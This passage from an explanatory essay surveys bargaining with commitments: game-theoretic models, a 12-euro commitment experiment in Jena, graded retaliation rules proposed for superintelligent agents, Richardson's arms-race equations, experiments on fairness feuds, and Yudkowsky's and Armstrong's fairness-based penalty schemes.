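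Players can still clash when they share this information. Suppose again that backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie. Dutta finds an equilibrium in which both players demand everything, whatever the chance of a high cost, even if they know they will both face the same cost. When backing down is free for both, each is willing to do it if the other won't, so either could be the one to give way. If both expect player 2 to give way in every such case, player 2 can't do better by demanding less.

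The result changes if the cost can also take values in between and each player observes it with a slight error. Suppose player 1 demands 70, player 2 demands 60, and both face the same cost of backing down. Player 1 can get 40 by accepting player 2's offer, and player 2 can get 30 by accepting player 1's. If the cost is 35, player 1 backs down because doing so yields a gain of 5, whereas player 2 would lose 5. If the cost is above 40, neither backs down, and there is an impasse.

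If the cost is below 30, either player could reasonably back down, but when both observe the cost with a very small error, player 1, who made the larger demand, is the one who does. A player who observes a cost of 29 can't rule out that the other has observed a cost of 31, at which player 2 would certainly stick to its demand. This doubt affects what they do at 29, which affects what they expect of each other at 28, and so on all the way down, so the outcome doesn't depend on expectations alone.

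Each player therefore wants to be the one who asked for slightly less, so any pair of incompatible demands gives at least one of them a reason to ask for less. Dutta shows that no equilibrium involves an impasse if both players face the same cost and choose their demands without randomizing. If their costs are independent, there is no impasse in equilibrium as long as the costs tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution, where every value in the range is equally likely. Disagreement becomes possible again when costs tend to be low, because when a player makes a large demand, the other player's cost is more likely to be low enough for them to give way.

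The two models suit different kinds of commitment. An instruction to a delegate who may be unreachable later is much like the commitments in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, because whether it holds does not depend on the size of the demand. A promise backed by public opinion is closer to those in Dutta's model, because the person who made it still chooses whether to keep it. Frequent clashes over the entire pie seem much more likely with instructions to delegates.

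### When everyone has to agree

With more than two bargainers, the voting rule also affects how much they demand. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, model a group that divides a pie over as many rounds as it needs. At the start of each round, every player can try to commit to rejecting any share below some minimum, but each attempt may fail. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, they start again with new commitments, and the delay makes the pie worth less to them.

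Suppose three players must agree unanimously on how to divide a pie, and each round of delay reduces the value of a share by 10%. There is always an equilibrium in which each player demands so much that a deal is possible only if at least two of the three commitments fail. If commitments hold half the time, each player demands about 45% of the pie, and the chance of agreement in any round is 50%. If they hold 90% of the time, each demands about 87%, and the chance of agreement is less than 3%. The players then lose more than three quarters of the pie's value through delay.

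With three players, there may also be a peaceful equilibrium in which each commits to a third. This commitment protects a player from a proposer who would otherwise offer it very little. But a player who asks for more than a third gains whenever someone else's commitment fails, so the peaceful equilibrium survives only if commitments hold at least 63% of the time. The threshold rises to 92% with ten players and 97% with 27, the number of European Union member states. Below the threshold, every equilibrium in the model involves some delay.

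Under majority rule, a player who makes a large demand risks getting nothing, because a proposer needs only some of the votes and will seek them from the players who demand least. Players therefore undercut each other until nobody commits to demanding more than they could expect to get by waiting for another round, and they reach agreement at once. Miettinen and Vanberg show that this happens under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all but one member to agree.

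Majority rule also has drawbacks. With three players, the proposer takes more than two thirds of the pie and one of the others gets nothing. In real organizations, a majority can also adopt decisions that harm the members it outvotes, a possibility the model leaves out. Two agents can't use majority rule, because neither can reach a deal without the other.

### Dividing twelve euros

People may behave quite differently from the agents in these models. An early experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let one side bargain through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Whichever side sent the delegate benefited, but because only one side had a delegate, two simultaneous commitments could not clash.

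In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let bargainers make incompatible commitments. They recruited 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had each pair divide 12 euros in whole euros. The proposer suggested a division, and the responder decided the smallest share they would accept. If the pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so agreeing earned the pair an extra 10 euros.

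There were three treatments, with 96 students in each. The predicted divisions assume that people care only about their own money.

| Treatment | Who could commit | Predicted division (proposer, responder) |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Nobody | 12, 0 |
| Unilateral | The responder | 2, 10 |
| Simultaneous | Both, without seeing the other's choice | 2, 10 |

A commitment cost nothing, always held, and blocked any division that gave the player less than they had committed to. Both players saw the commitments before the proposer suggested a division. The students kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner in each. After every round, they learned what they and their partner had done and earned.

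In the simultaneous treatment, a proposer had nothing to gain by committing to more than 2 euros. A proposer who waited could see the responder's commitment, offer exactly that amount and keep the rest. Committing only added the risk of a clash. A responder who understood this could safely commit to 10. This prediction depends on ruling out commitments that can only hurt the proposer. Otherwise, any two commitments that added up to exactly 12 euros could be part of an equilibrium, as in the Nash demand game, provided that the proposer kept at least 2.

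Responders were much more modest than predicted, and none committed to 10 euros. Their average commitment was an estimated 6.4 euros, treating a choice of 6 as anywhere between 6 and 7, and the typical responder asked for about half. Responders asked for slightly more when only they could commit, by about a third of a euro in the final round. The risk of a clash seems to have made them a little more careful.

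Proposers committed in the simultaneous treatment, though the authors predicted they would have no reason to. Their commitments also clustered around the even split. By the later rounds, almost everyone in either role was committing to 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible commitments had practically disappeared.

This modesty raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains that pairs secured. In the ultimatum treatment, proposers kept about 60% of the money on average, responders often rejected small offers, and the agreement rate didn't improve with experience. In the other two treatments, the agreement rate rose until nearly all pairs agreed. By the last round, pairs were 21 percentage points more likely to agree in the unilateral treatment than in the ultimatum treatment, and 26 points more likely in the simultaneous one.

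Pairs agreed less often in the early rounds. In the simultaneous treatment, the agreement rate rose by about 1.8 percentage points a round, or 27 points over 15 rounds, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the pairs failed to agree at the start. Not all of these failures were overlaps, since a proposer could also offer less than the responder had committed to accept. Still, the first few rounds are probably a better guide than the last few to how agents will behave when they bargain only once.

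The students also had two ideas of a fair division. An even split of the money gives each player 6 euros. An even split of the gains from agreeing gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5, because the proposer already has 2 euros to fall back on. If the proposer had committed to 7 and the responder to 6, their claims would have overlapped by 1 euro and they would have lost the 10-euro gain from agreeing. With experience, nearly all the proposers stopped claiming the extra euro. Schelling's remarks on wage demands may help to explain this. He thought that firm commitments usually rest on a principle or a round number, and an equal share of 12 euros is both. He found it hard to imagine a union standing immovably on $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would do as well.

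With commitments, responders earned about 1.2 euros more per round than in the ultimatum treatment. By the end, proposers were earning about as much as proposers in the ultimatum treatment, because they reached agreement more often.

### Why the students asked for half

A general dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't fully explain these results. A responder who could commit alone was in almost the same strategic position as a proposer in the ultimatum treatment, yet asked for much less. If people wanted equal shares, the proposers should have asked for just as little. Chlaß and Miettinen also consider whether people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. This could explain how responders behaved when they alone could commit. But it also predicts that responders would commit to more than proposers when both could commit, and by the last round there was no difference between them.

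The paper favors two other explanations. The first is reciprocity. A player who commits to a large share takes good options away from the other player, who may then reject a deal out of spite, while a player who commits to half leaves the other a fair outcome to accept. The second is that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many divisions and the responder can only accept or refuse, so a modest commitment by the responder makes their positions more equal. A questionnaire on moral reasoning gave this second explanation some support, since students who reasoned in terms of equal rights were more likely to behave as it predicts.

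The experiment doesn't test the prediction of conflict in 81% of cases, because every commitment in it held and none cost anything. The setting also favoured agreement, since the players were dividing money, could all see the even split, and had 16 chances to learn what others would do. Commitments couldn't overlap by less than one euro, or about 8% of the total, and an overlap of that size caused the same impasse as a larger one. Neither player could retaliate, so a clash led only to the loss of the deal.

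### How firmly people choose to commit

The students in Jena could choose how much to demand but not how firmly to commit to it. Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders choose both. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, each responder in this experiment named a minimum acceptable offer and a cost they would pay for accepting less. The proposer saw both before making an offer.

The cost of accepting less than the stated minimum determines whether that minimum is credible. Suppose a responder names a minimum of 6 euros and a cost of 2, and would get nothing without a deal. If the proposer offers 5, the responder does better to accept and keep 3 after paying the cost. The responder would gain from accepting any offer above 2, so the minimum of 6 has little credibility. With a cost of 6 or more, the responder has no reason to accept less than the minimum.

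Proposers conceded more to responders who chose a high enough cost for abandoning their commitment. Even so, many responders committed only partially, at a cost low enough that they could still back down if the proposer turned out to be unwilling to give in. This reduced their bargaining power somewhat.

The proposers in this experiment could commit too, and the experimenters varied whether responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Knowing it did not change how responders committed. Chlaß and Miettinen infer from this that the risk of an impasse didn't influence the bargaining. In their own experiment, by contrast, responders became slightly more modest when proposers could also commit. One possible reason for the difference is that Chlaß and Miettinen's students could not back down after a clash, while a partially committed responder in the other experiment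 could still accept a lower offer and pay the cost.

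## When retaliation turns a small overlap into a large loss

In the Jena experiment, an overlap of one euro cost a pair the whole ten-euro gain from agreeing. Agents that choose their own commitments can choose how much damage an overlap will do. Under the rule in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, the damage rises with the overlap, but each agent also retaliates for the other's retaliation, so the total loss can be many times larger than the original overlap.

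### The 2025 rule step by step

Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie and begin with half each. Each first destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, the share left over after its own demand. Both are now 2 points short of their demands. Each then retaliates by destroying half a point of the other's share for every point of its own shortfall, so both lose another point. Each is now 3 points short, which calls for 1.5 points of retaliation in total. Each has inflicted only 1, so it destroys another half point, and so on.

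| Step | Each agent loses | Each agent's share | Each agent's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | – | 50 | 1 |
| Cut to 49 | 1 | 49 | 2 |
| First retaliation | 1 | 48 | 3 |
| Second retaliation | 0.5 | 47.5 | 3.5 |
| Third retaliation | 0.25 | 47.25 | 3.75 |
| End point | – | 47 | 4 |

At 47%, each agent is 4 points short and has destroyed 2 points of the other's share in retaliation. Those 2 points are half of each agent's shortfall, so neither has a reason to destroy more. The agents can work this out in advance and go straight to 47%.

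The post stops at this example, so the general formulas below are new and not the post's own. Call the overlap o and the retaliation rate k, and suppose both agents use the same rate. The first cut leaves each agent short by o, because it gets only what the other's demand leaves over. Retaliation then adds k times the other agent's shortfall. If both shortfalls settle at s, then

s = o + ks, which gives s = o/(1 − k).

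The total loss is the two shortfalls added together, minus the overlap, which was never there to lose:

2o/(1 − k) − o = o(1 + k)/(1 − k).

With an overlap of 2 points and a retaliation rate k of 0.5, each shortfall is 4 points and the total loss is 6. Each round of retaliation does k times as much damage as the round before. The formulas hold only if k is below 1 and both agents still have something left to destroy. If k is 1, the rounds never get smaller, and the agents stop only when nothing is left to destroy.

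| Retaliation rate (k) | Demands of 51 and 51: each gets | Total loss | Demands of 60 and 60: each gets | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 38 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At a rate of 1 or more, a graded rule produces the same result as an all-or-nothing rule, only more slowly. Two agents who demand 60 each lose everything after two rounds of retaliation, and two who demand 51 each lose everything after 25 rounds.

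At a rate of k = 0.5, the agents together lose 3 points for every point of overlap, so a 2-point overlap loses them only 6 points. If they each demand 60, they each end up with 20, half of what either could have had by asking for 40. Restraint limits the damage from small overlaps much better than from large ones. With equal demands, nothing is left once the overlap reaches 100(1 − k)/(1 + k) points, which is about 33 points at a rate of 0.5 and only about 5 at a rate of 0.9.

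According to the post, a large overlap would destroy much more of the pie, but superintelligent agents would probably guess each other's demands well. The students in Jena learned to do this, but they had 16 rounds of practice. Several of the theoretical models, however, predict overlaps of 20 points or more.

For agents that differ only about what is fair, a rate of 0.5 would be much better than all-out conflict. In the earlier shared-machine example, one agent demanded 90 of the 150 hours and the other demanded 75. Under an all-or-nothing rule, they would lose all 150 hours over an overlap of 15. At a rate of 0.5, they would lose 45 hours, leaving 60 for the first agent and 45 for the second.

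When retaliation rates are equal, both agents lose the same number of points, even if one demanded much more. If one demands 70 and the other 51, the overlap is 21 and each gets 42 points less than it demanded, which leaves the first with 28 and the second with 9. The more modest agent gets less than a third of what the greedier one gets, although the greedier one might have demanded less if it had expected this.

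### Retaliating for retaliation

These losses grow so quickly because each agent counts the damage from the other's retaliation as part of its own shortfall. If each agent instead retaliated only for the first cut, it would get o + ko less than it demanded, and the total loss would be o(1 + 2k). At a rate of 0.9, two agents who each demanded 51 would get 47.2 each, instead of the 31 they get under the original rule. At a rate of 1, they would each get 47.

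A single round of retaliation is enough to make a demand of 70% somewhat risky. At a rate of 0.5, an agent that demanded 70 against the other's 51 would fall first to 49 and then to 38.5. To create this risk, the post's author also wants each agent to retaliate, if only slightly, against the other's retaliation, but the case for that is weaker than the case for retaliating at all.

A single round may be hard to arrange, though, because both agents have to agree on which damage belongs to the first cut and which is retaliation. Two AIs that can read each other's commitments might manage this, but people in a feud often can't, because each side sees its own latest blow as a response to the other's.

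### When only one side holds back

Agents may also retaliate at different rates. If agent 1's rate is k₁ and agent 2's is k₂, their shortfalls satisfy

s₁ = o + k₂s₂ and s₂ = o + k₁s₁.

Solving these gives s₁ = o(1 + k₂)/(1 − k₁k₂). The formula for agent 2's shortfall is the same with the two rates swapped. The process settles if the product of the rates is below 1 and neither agent has run out of pie. One restrained agent can therefore stop runaway retaliation even if the other retaliates heavily.

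Suppose both demand 51, and agent 1 destroys 2 points for every point it falls short. The outcome then depends on agent 2:

| Agent 2's rate | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 45 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 46 | 39 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 0 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Agent 2 does best if it doesn't retaliate, although it still gets less than agent 1. If agent 2 retaliates at a rate of 0.5, the product reaches 1 and the damage keeps growing until it has nothing left. Agent 1 keeps 23.5 points, because agent 2's shortfall can't exceed its demand of 51.

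More generally, once the demands are fixed, an agent cannot gain by retaliating under this rule, and it loses more if the other agent retaliates too. Any benefit has to come earlier, from how the prospect of retaliation affects what others demand. An agent would therefore need to bind itself to retaliate, because after a clash it would prefer not to.

If two players in repeated dealings each repay the other's last move in kind, a single injury can echo between them indefinitely. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested returning slightly less than one received, so that the echo fades. If both players return nine tenths of each blow, the blows eventually add up to ten times the first one, compared with only twice the first if they return half. In the bargaining example, a rate of 0.9 prevents runaway retaliation but still turns an overlap of 2 points into a loss of 38.

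### Richardson's arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, found the same kind of condition for arms races. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* sets out his equations. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the retaliation rate, they are

dx/dt = r₁y − c₁x + g₁

dy/dt = r₂x − c₂y + g₂.

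Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the speeds at which those levels change. Each country builds up in response to the other's arms, at rate r. The fatigue and expense of keeping up its own arms hold it back, at rate c. The constant g stands for a country's grievances against the other, and is negative if the country is content.

The two countries settle at a steady level of arms if c₁c₂ is greater than r₁r₂. If c₁c₂ is smaller, they move further and further from that level. The retaliation rule is the special case in which both fatigue rates are 1 and both grievances equal the overlap. Richardson's formula for each country's steady level is then the same as the formula for each agent's shortfall.

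Grievances affect where the balance point lies, but they don't appear in the stability condition, so only reactions and fatigue determine whether the countries settle there. Two content countries can still have an arms race if they react strongly enough to each other's weapons. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness. Similarly, two bargainers with nearly compatible demands can destroy everything if they retaliate at high rates, while two greedier bargainers with low rates may not.

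Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He treated trade between the alliances as a sign of good will that offset some of their military spending. For simplicity, he assumed that both alliances had the same reaction and fatigue rates. The equations then predict that the yearly increase in total spending rises linearly with the total.

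| Year | Combined defence budgets (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 |

The four yearly increases, plotted against spending, fall very close to a straight line. The line implies that spending would have held steady at about £195 million, and that every £100 million above this level added about £73 million a year. In 1909 the countries were spending only about 2% more than this level. Four years later, they were spending 45% more than in 1909.

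The fit is striking, but it rests on four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that different processes could produce the same growth. Each country's arms industry might have pushed up spending on its own, or both sides might have been responding to a third country. Most surveys of later research find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit them between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down about when both became nuclear powers. Richardson also noted that other wars had not followed arms races.

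Richardson also said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This is a serious weakness in a theory of governments, which can notice that they are in a spiral and change course. It matters less for agents that have committed to a retaliation rate, since their commitments may prevent them from changing course even if they notice the spiral. The equations may therefore describe such agents better than they described the countries of Europe.

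Larger groups are less stable. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair would be stable by itself. The same is true of the retaliation rule. Suppose each of three agents destroys half a point of each other agent's share for every point its own share falls short. Between any two of them, the losses would level off. With all three, if two agents are each a point short, the third loses half a point to each of them, or a full point in total, so the damage keeps growing.

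Richardson also considered countries that react only to the difference between the other's arms and their own. Their arms levels always settle, so he rejected this as an adequate description because arms races do happen. The equivalent rule for bargainers would be to retaliate only if you have fallen further short than the other side. This would prevent runaway retaliation, but it would also prevent any retaliation at all, because the first cut leaves both agents short by the same amount, however much each demanded.

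### When agents misjudge the damage

All these calculations assume that each agent knows its own shortfall. If each agent instead overestimates its shortfall by a factor of m, an agent that means to retaliate at rate k actually retaliates at rate km. The process settles only if km is below 1, so k must be below 1/m.

With demands of 51 and a retaliation rate of 0.5, agents that overestimate the harm they suffer by 20% end up with 46 each, only a point less than with accurate estimates. If they overestimate it by 50%, they end up with 43. If both estimate twice the actual harm, the effective rate is 1 and they lose everything, although each believes it is returning only half the harm it has suffered.

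If only one agent makes the twofold error, the product of the rates is 0.5 and the process still settles. The mistaken agent gets 45 and the other gets 43. A single agent's error would have to be fourfold to cause a runaway.

An error of fixed size is less dangerous. Suppose two agents each demand 50, so there is no overlap, but each believes it has received one point less than it has. At a retaliation rate of 0.5, each loses one point as a result. At a rate of 0.9, each loses 9. Like a grievance in Richardson's equations, the error changes where the agents settle but can't stop them from settling.

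### Returning the same force

People can escalate even when they are trying to return exactly what they received. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of participants take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor started the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The experimenters had told each participant to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

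The force rose by an average of 38% on each turn. After eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times the starting force. It rose significantly in all six pairs.

Shergill and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 12 people, to find the cause. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person then reproduced the force on the same finger, either by pressing with the right hand or by moving a joystick that controlled the motor. People used too much force when they pressed directly but were much more accurate with the joystick. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts the sensations a person's own movements will cause and weakens them, so that a self-produced force feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. Two children who each insist that the other hit harder may therefore both be correctly reporting what they felt.

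Compared with the joystick, direct pressing added a fixed 0.5 newtons or so and made the force rise 49% more steeply as the target force increased. The proportional increase is more worrying because it raises the effective retaliation rate. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, a later analysis of four force-matching datasets, one of them from 121 people, also treats the weakening as proportional.

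If people who mean to return 100% of a blow actually return 138%, they would have to aim for less than about 72% to prevent escalation. Aiming for 90% would not be enough. In the bargaining example, with a retaliation rate of 0.5, agents who overshoot by 38% would each get about 44.5% of the pie, compared with 47% for accurate agents.

These figures come from finger-pressing experiments, and there is no reason to expect the same error when a firm or an AI system estimates its losses. The joystick result suggests that even people may not make this error when they act through a machine. But bargainers can misjudge harm in other ways. An agent might count damage to its reputation that the other side can't see, or blame the other side for losses that had some other cause.

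### Feuds over what is fair

Besides misjudging how much harm they have suffered, people may disagree about whether they deserved it. Someone who thinks a punishment was unjustified may treat it as a new offence. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening studied this in *Normative conflicts and feuds* (2012) with a public-good game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to contribute to a project that benefits everyone. The group earns most if all contribute fully, but each member earns more by contributing less. Members could pay to punish one another, and those punished could retaliate.

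In some groups, everyone benefited equally from the project. In others, some members benefited more, so two fairness rules were plausible: everyone should contribute the same amount, or those who gain more should contribute more so that everyone earns the same. A member who faithfully followed one rule could look like a cheat to someone who held the other, much as the agents who shared the machine each saw the other as a bully.

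Punishment was much more likely to start a feud in the groups with unequal benefits. *Covenants before the swords* (Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2020), a later paper with two of the same authors, reports that the difference was about threefold. The threat of a feud kept people contributing at similar levels in both kinds of group. But where benefits were unequal, the losses from feuds cancelled out the gains from the extra cooperation.

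The participants couldn't talk to each other, so it is unclear whether they fought because they really disagreed or because they didn't know what the others thought fair. Koch and colleagues suggest that some of the punishment may have been an attempt to communicate. In their own experiment, group members again benefited unequally but could talk, either from the start or only from halfway through.

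Nearly 90% of the groups that could talk from the start reached an understanding about who should contribute what, even though members often held different views of fairness. Punishment was about 95% lower in groups with such an understanding than in groups without one. Part of that difference may arise because easygoing groups agree more easily. Groups that had already feuded before they could talk were less likely to reach an understanding. Agents in a commitment race are at least as badly placed as the groups that talked late, because they commit before they discuss fairness, if they discuss it at all.

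Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, found that disagreement about fairness did not harm cooperation. They asked 192 people how much each member of a three-person group should contribute if one member gained 50% more from the project than the other two. They then sorted the participants into groups that either agreed or disagreed, without telling them so. Each person had 20 points to contribute. In the disagreeing groups, the most opposed members differed by an average of 7.7 points on how much more the high earner should give, compared with 1.2 points in the agreeing groups.

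Both kinds of group contributed about two thirds of their money over ten rounds. Members punished those who contributed little, but didn't use punishment to impose their own view of fairness. This may explain the difference from the earlier experiment, because a disagreement about fairness doesn't cause a feud if nobody enforces their own view. An agent that commits to punishing unfair demands has committed to enforcing its own view of fairness.

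Otten and colleagues also asked people what they thought the others would consider fair. About 60% expected the others to hold exactly their own view, although opinions varied widely, with only about 20% supporting each of the three most popular views. People can evidently be quite wrong about what others consider fair. But high earners reported roughly the same views as the other participants, even after ten rounds of play. If bargainers don't adopt whichever rule favours them, their ideas of fairness should produce overlaps less often.

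Who punishes also affects whether the punishment provokes retaliation. *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Munoz and Nikiforakis, 2023) compared identical punishments by the victim of an offence and by an uninvolved third party. The victim's punishment was 66.3% more likely to provoke retaliation, and the retaliation cost victims 64.6% more in earnings. Survey respondents were also more inclined to suspect the victim of ulterior motives. When two agents bargain alone, any punishment comes from an agent with a stake in the outcome.

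People sometimes avoid feuds by not punishing in the first place. In another set of experiments by Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann, participants could retaliate for as many stages as they liked in each of ten rounds. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* reports that feuds were rare because participants chose strategies that prevented them. But when participants could recognize each other from round to round, and so carry a grudge forward, they became much less willing to punish selfish behaviour. Cooperation declined over time, and they earned less than people in a version where nobody could retaliate against a punishment.

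## Whether graded penalties deter larger demands

A low retaliation rate limits the damage from a small overlap, but it also makes larger demands safer. The demand for 70% in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* carried no risk because the other agent never retaliated. An all-or-nothing rule makes demanding 70% dangerous, but it does the same to a demand for 51%. A useful penalty has to be large enough to make greed unprofitable, yet small enough that two agents who honestly disagree about fairness can still share most of the value.

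### Unfair deals that cost both sides

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested a principle for this. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gets 12 from four rounds of cooperation and 8 from four rounds of defection. The players can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements.

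Suppose agent 2 will cooperate in only three of the four rounds, and only if agent 1 cooperates in all of them. If agent 1 accepts, it gets 9 points, compared with 8 if they both keep defecting, and agent 2 gets 14. But if agent 1's code shows that it accepts such deals, nobody who reads the code will offer it anything better, so Yudkowsky thinks it should obviously refuse.

The harder case is an opponent that sincerely disagrees about what is fair and isn't trying to exploit anyone. For example, agent 1 thinks 12 each is fair, while agent 2 thinks this favours agent 1 and that the fair division is 11 for agent 1 and 13 for agent 2.

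| Outcome (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | Accepts | This is its fair point |
| 11, 13 | Refuses | Agent 2 would profit from its own idea of fairness |
| 10, 11 | Accepts | Agent 2 gets less than the 12 it could have had |
| 8, 8 | Falls back on this | They have found no deal that both accept |

Under this principle, an agent accepts an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would have at the point the agent considers fair. Agent 2 can accept a deal that gives agent 1 10 points and itself 11 for the same reason, since it thinks agent 1 deserved 11. Both agents lose points, but neither has rewarded the other for a self-serving view of fairness.

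To find such a deal, each agent can list outcomes, starting at the point it considers fair and getting worse for both sides at every step. Yudkowsky's example starts with 100 for each agent, then gives the agent making the list 98 and the other 99, then 96 and 98. The agents settle on an outcome that both lists allow. He suggests stopping well before the fallback if the division becomes too lopsided.

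On this list, the other side loses one point for every two the agent loses. That is a retaliation rate of 0.5, so the list describes the same trade-off as the linear rule in the 2025 post. The earlier numbers also fit this rate. Demands of 12 and 13 exceed the available 24 by 1, so each agent gets 2 less than it demanded, which leaves them with 10 and 11.

Yudkowsky adds that an agent shouldn't offer a more generous list to opponents who claim a more self-serving idea of fairness, since that would reward the claim. He also says the agent must consider what else the other side could do. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price is no penalty if the buyer can get the other half next door on the same terms. The principle also takes the fair point as given, so an agent can use it to decide how to respond to a disagreement about fairness, but not to decide who is right.

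### A worked example with a small penalty

Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, turned the principle into a formal procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure takes the outcomes that belong to every player's set and picks one that it can't improve for any player without making another worse off. Garrabrant proves that such an outcome exists for any number of players if each player always has an acceptable response to what the others do and these responses vary continuously. The proof doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good.

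In one example, two players again face a prisoner's dilemma, this time choosing how often to cooperate. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each player thinks it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player therefore caps the other's payoff at 0.8, and lowers that cap by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1.

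Since the players are in the same position, they end up with the same payoff, x. It has to satisfy

x = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − x).

This gives 0.9x = 0.69, so each player gets about 0.77. The penalty causes only about 0.03 of the loss. The other 0.2 arises because each player thinks the other deserves only 0.8.

If one player instead regarded 1 each as fair and kept the same penalty rate, it would get about 0.79 against the same opponent, so moderation helps, but only slightly. A penalty rate of 0.1 is low enough that a player might reasonably risk the larger demand in the hope of meeting someone who would let it have the full 1.1.

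### Leaving out the penalty

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler solution, in which each agent gets what the other thinks it deserves. In the four-round example, agent 2 thinks agent 1 deserves 11, and agent 1 thinks agent 2 deserves 12, so they get 11 and 12 instead of 10 and 11. If two agents each demand 51% of a pie, each gets 49%, and they lose only the 2 percentage points of overlap. Armstrong's solution is the linear rule with a retaliation rate of zero.

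An agent can't raise its own payoff by inflating its idea of fairness, because that idea determines only what the other side gets. Armstrong pointed out that no procedure can do better if neither player may get more than the other thinks fair.

Under Armstrong's solution, an agent can't lower its own payoff by inflating its idea of fairness. In a reply, one commenter imagined "pirates", who choose the outcome that is best for themselves and break ties by choosing the one that is worst for the other side. The solution gives pirates no reason to be generous, and it protects even less against an agent that mildly enjoys harming others. A tiny penalty would deter pirates. The commenter also argued that when the penalty is exactly zero, even a little noise in an agent or its communications can change what it does.

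Another commenter noticed that an agent could use its fair point as a threat, by promising to think the other side deserves less unless it makes concessions. The agent would lose nothing by making this threat. Armstrong agreed but said that every procedure has this weakness. Even if a coin toss decides who dictates the outcome, each side can promise to be a kinder dictator in return for a similar promise.

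A third suggestion was to avoid waste by giving the disputed share to somebody else. If Alice and Bob disagree, each gets what the other thinks is fair and Charlie gets the rest. But Charlie then gains from every disagreement and might bribe Alice or Bob to cause one. The commenter suggested leaving a little unallocated to make bribery less profitable, or adding more people to make it harder. The idea fails if everyone has to be a party to the deal, since nobody is left to take the disputed share.

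In the reply about pirates, the author also conceded a good deal to Armstrong, calling punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation and expecting agents who could fully inspect each other's decision procedures to need almost no penalty. That seems right for agents who already know they are facing neither pirates nor gamblers, but agents who must commit before they can inspect each other don't know this.

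### Refusing some of the time

An agent can also make the penalty random. The article *Ultimatum game* describes Yudkowsky's informal proposal for how a responder should act when the players are dividing $10. A responder who thinks $5 is fair shouldn't reject every lower offer, because then both players would get nothing if the proposer honestly thought $4.99 was fair. It also shouldn't accept every lower offer, because proposers who knew this would offer less.

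Under a graded penalty, the responder accepts low offers often enough to preserve most of the deal's value, but not often enough for the proposer to gain by making them. A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts 83% of the time, the proposer gets $4.98 on average, 2 cents less than from a fair offer of $5, and the responder gets $3.32.

Under the same rule, a responder that thinks 50% is fair should accept a demand for 51% with a probability just under 50/51, or about 98%. The other side then gets slightly less than 50% on average, and the expected loss is about 2% of the pie. In the table, agent 1 demands 50 and regards that as fair, while agent 2 demands more. The retaliation column assumes that both agents retaliate.

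| Agent 2 demands | Loss under an all-or-nothing rule | Loss with retaliation at a rate of 0.5 | Expected loss if agent 1 refuses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100 | 3 | about 2 |
| 60 | 100 | 30 | about 17 |
| 80 | 100 | 75 | about 38 |

Random refusal wastes less than retaliation because it barely punishes agent 2, which gets just under 50 whatever it demands. Agent 2 therefore can't profit by demanding more. Under retaliation, agent 2 gets less the more it demands: 49 if it demands 51, 40 if it demands 60, and 25 if it demands 80.

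The averages don't show the difference in risk. Retaliation over a one-point overlap means a certain loss of 3 points, while random refusal brings a 2% chance of losing everything. If a failed bargain means a war rather than a missed sale, an agent might prefer the certain loss. An agent that uses random refusal would also need to prove that it will refuse at random, because a proposer who suspects it of always accepting has no reason to limit the demand.

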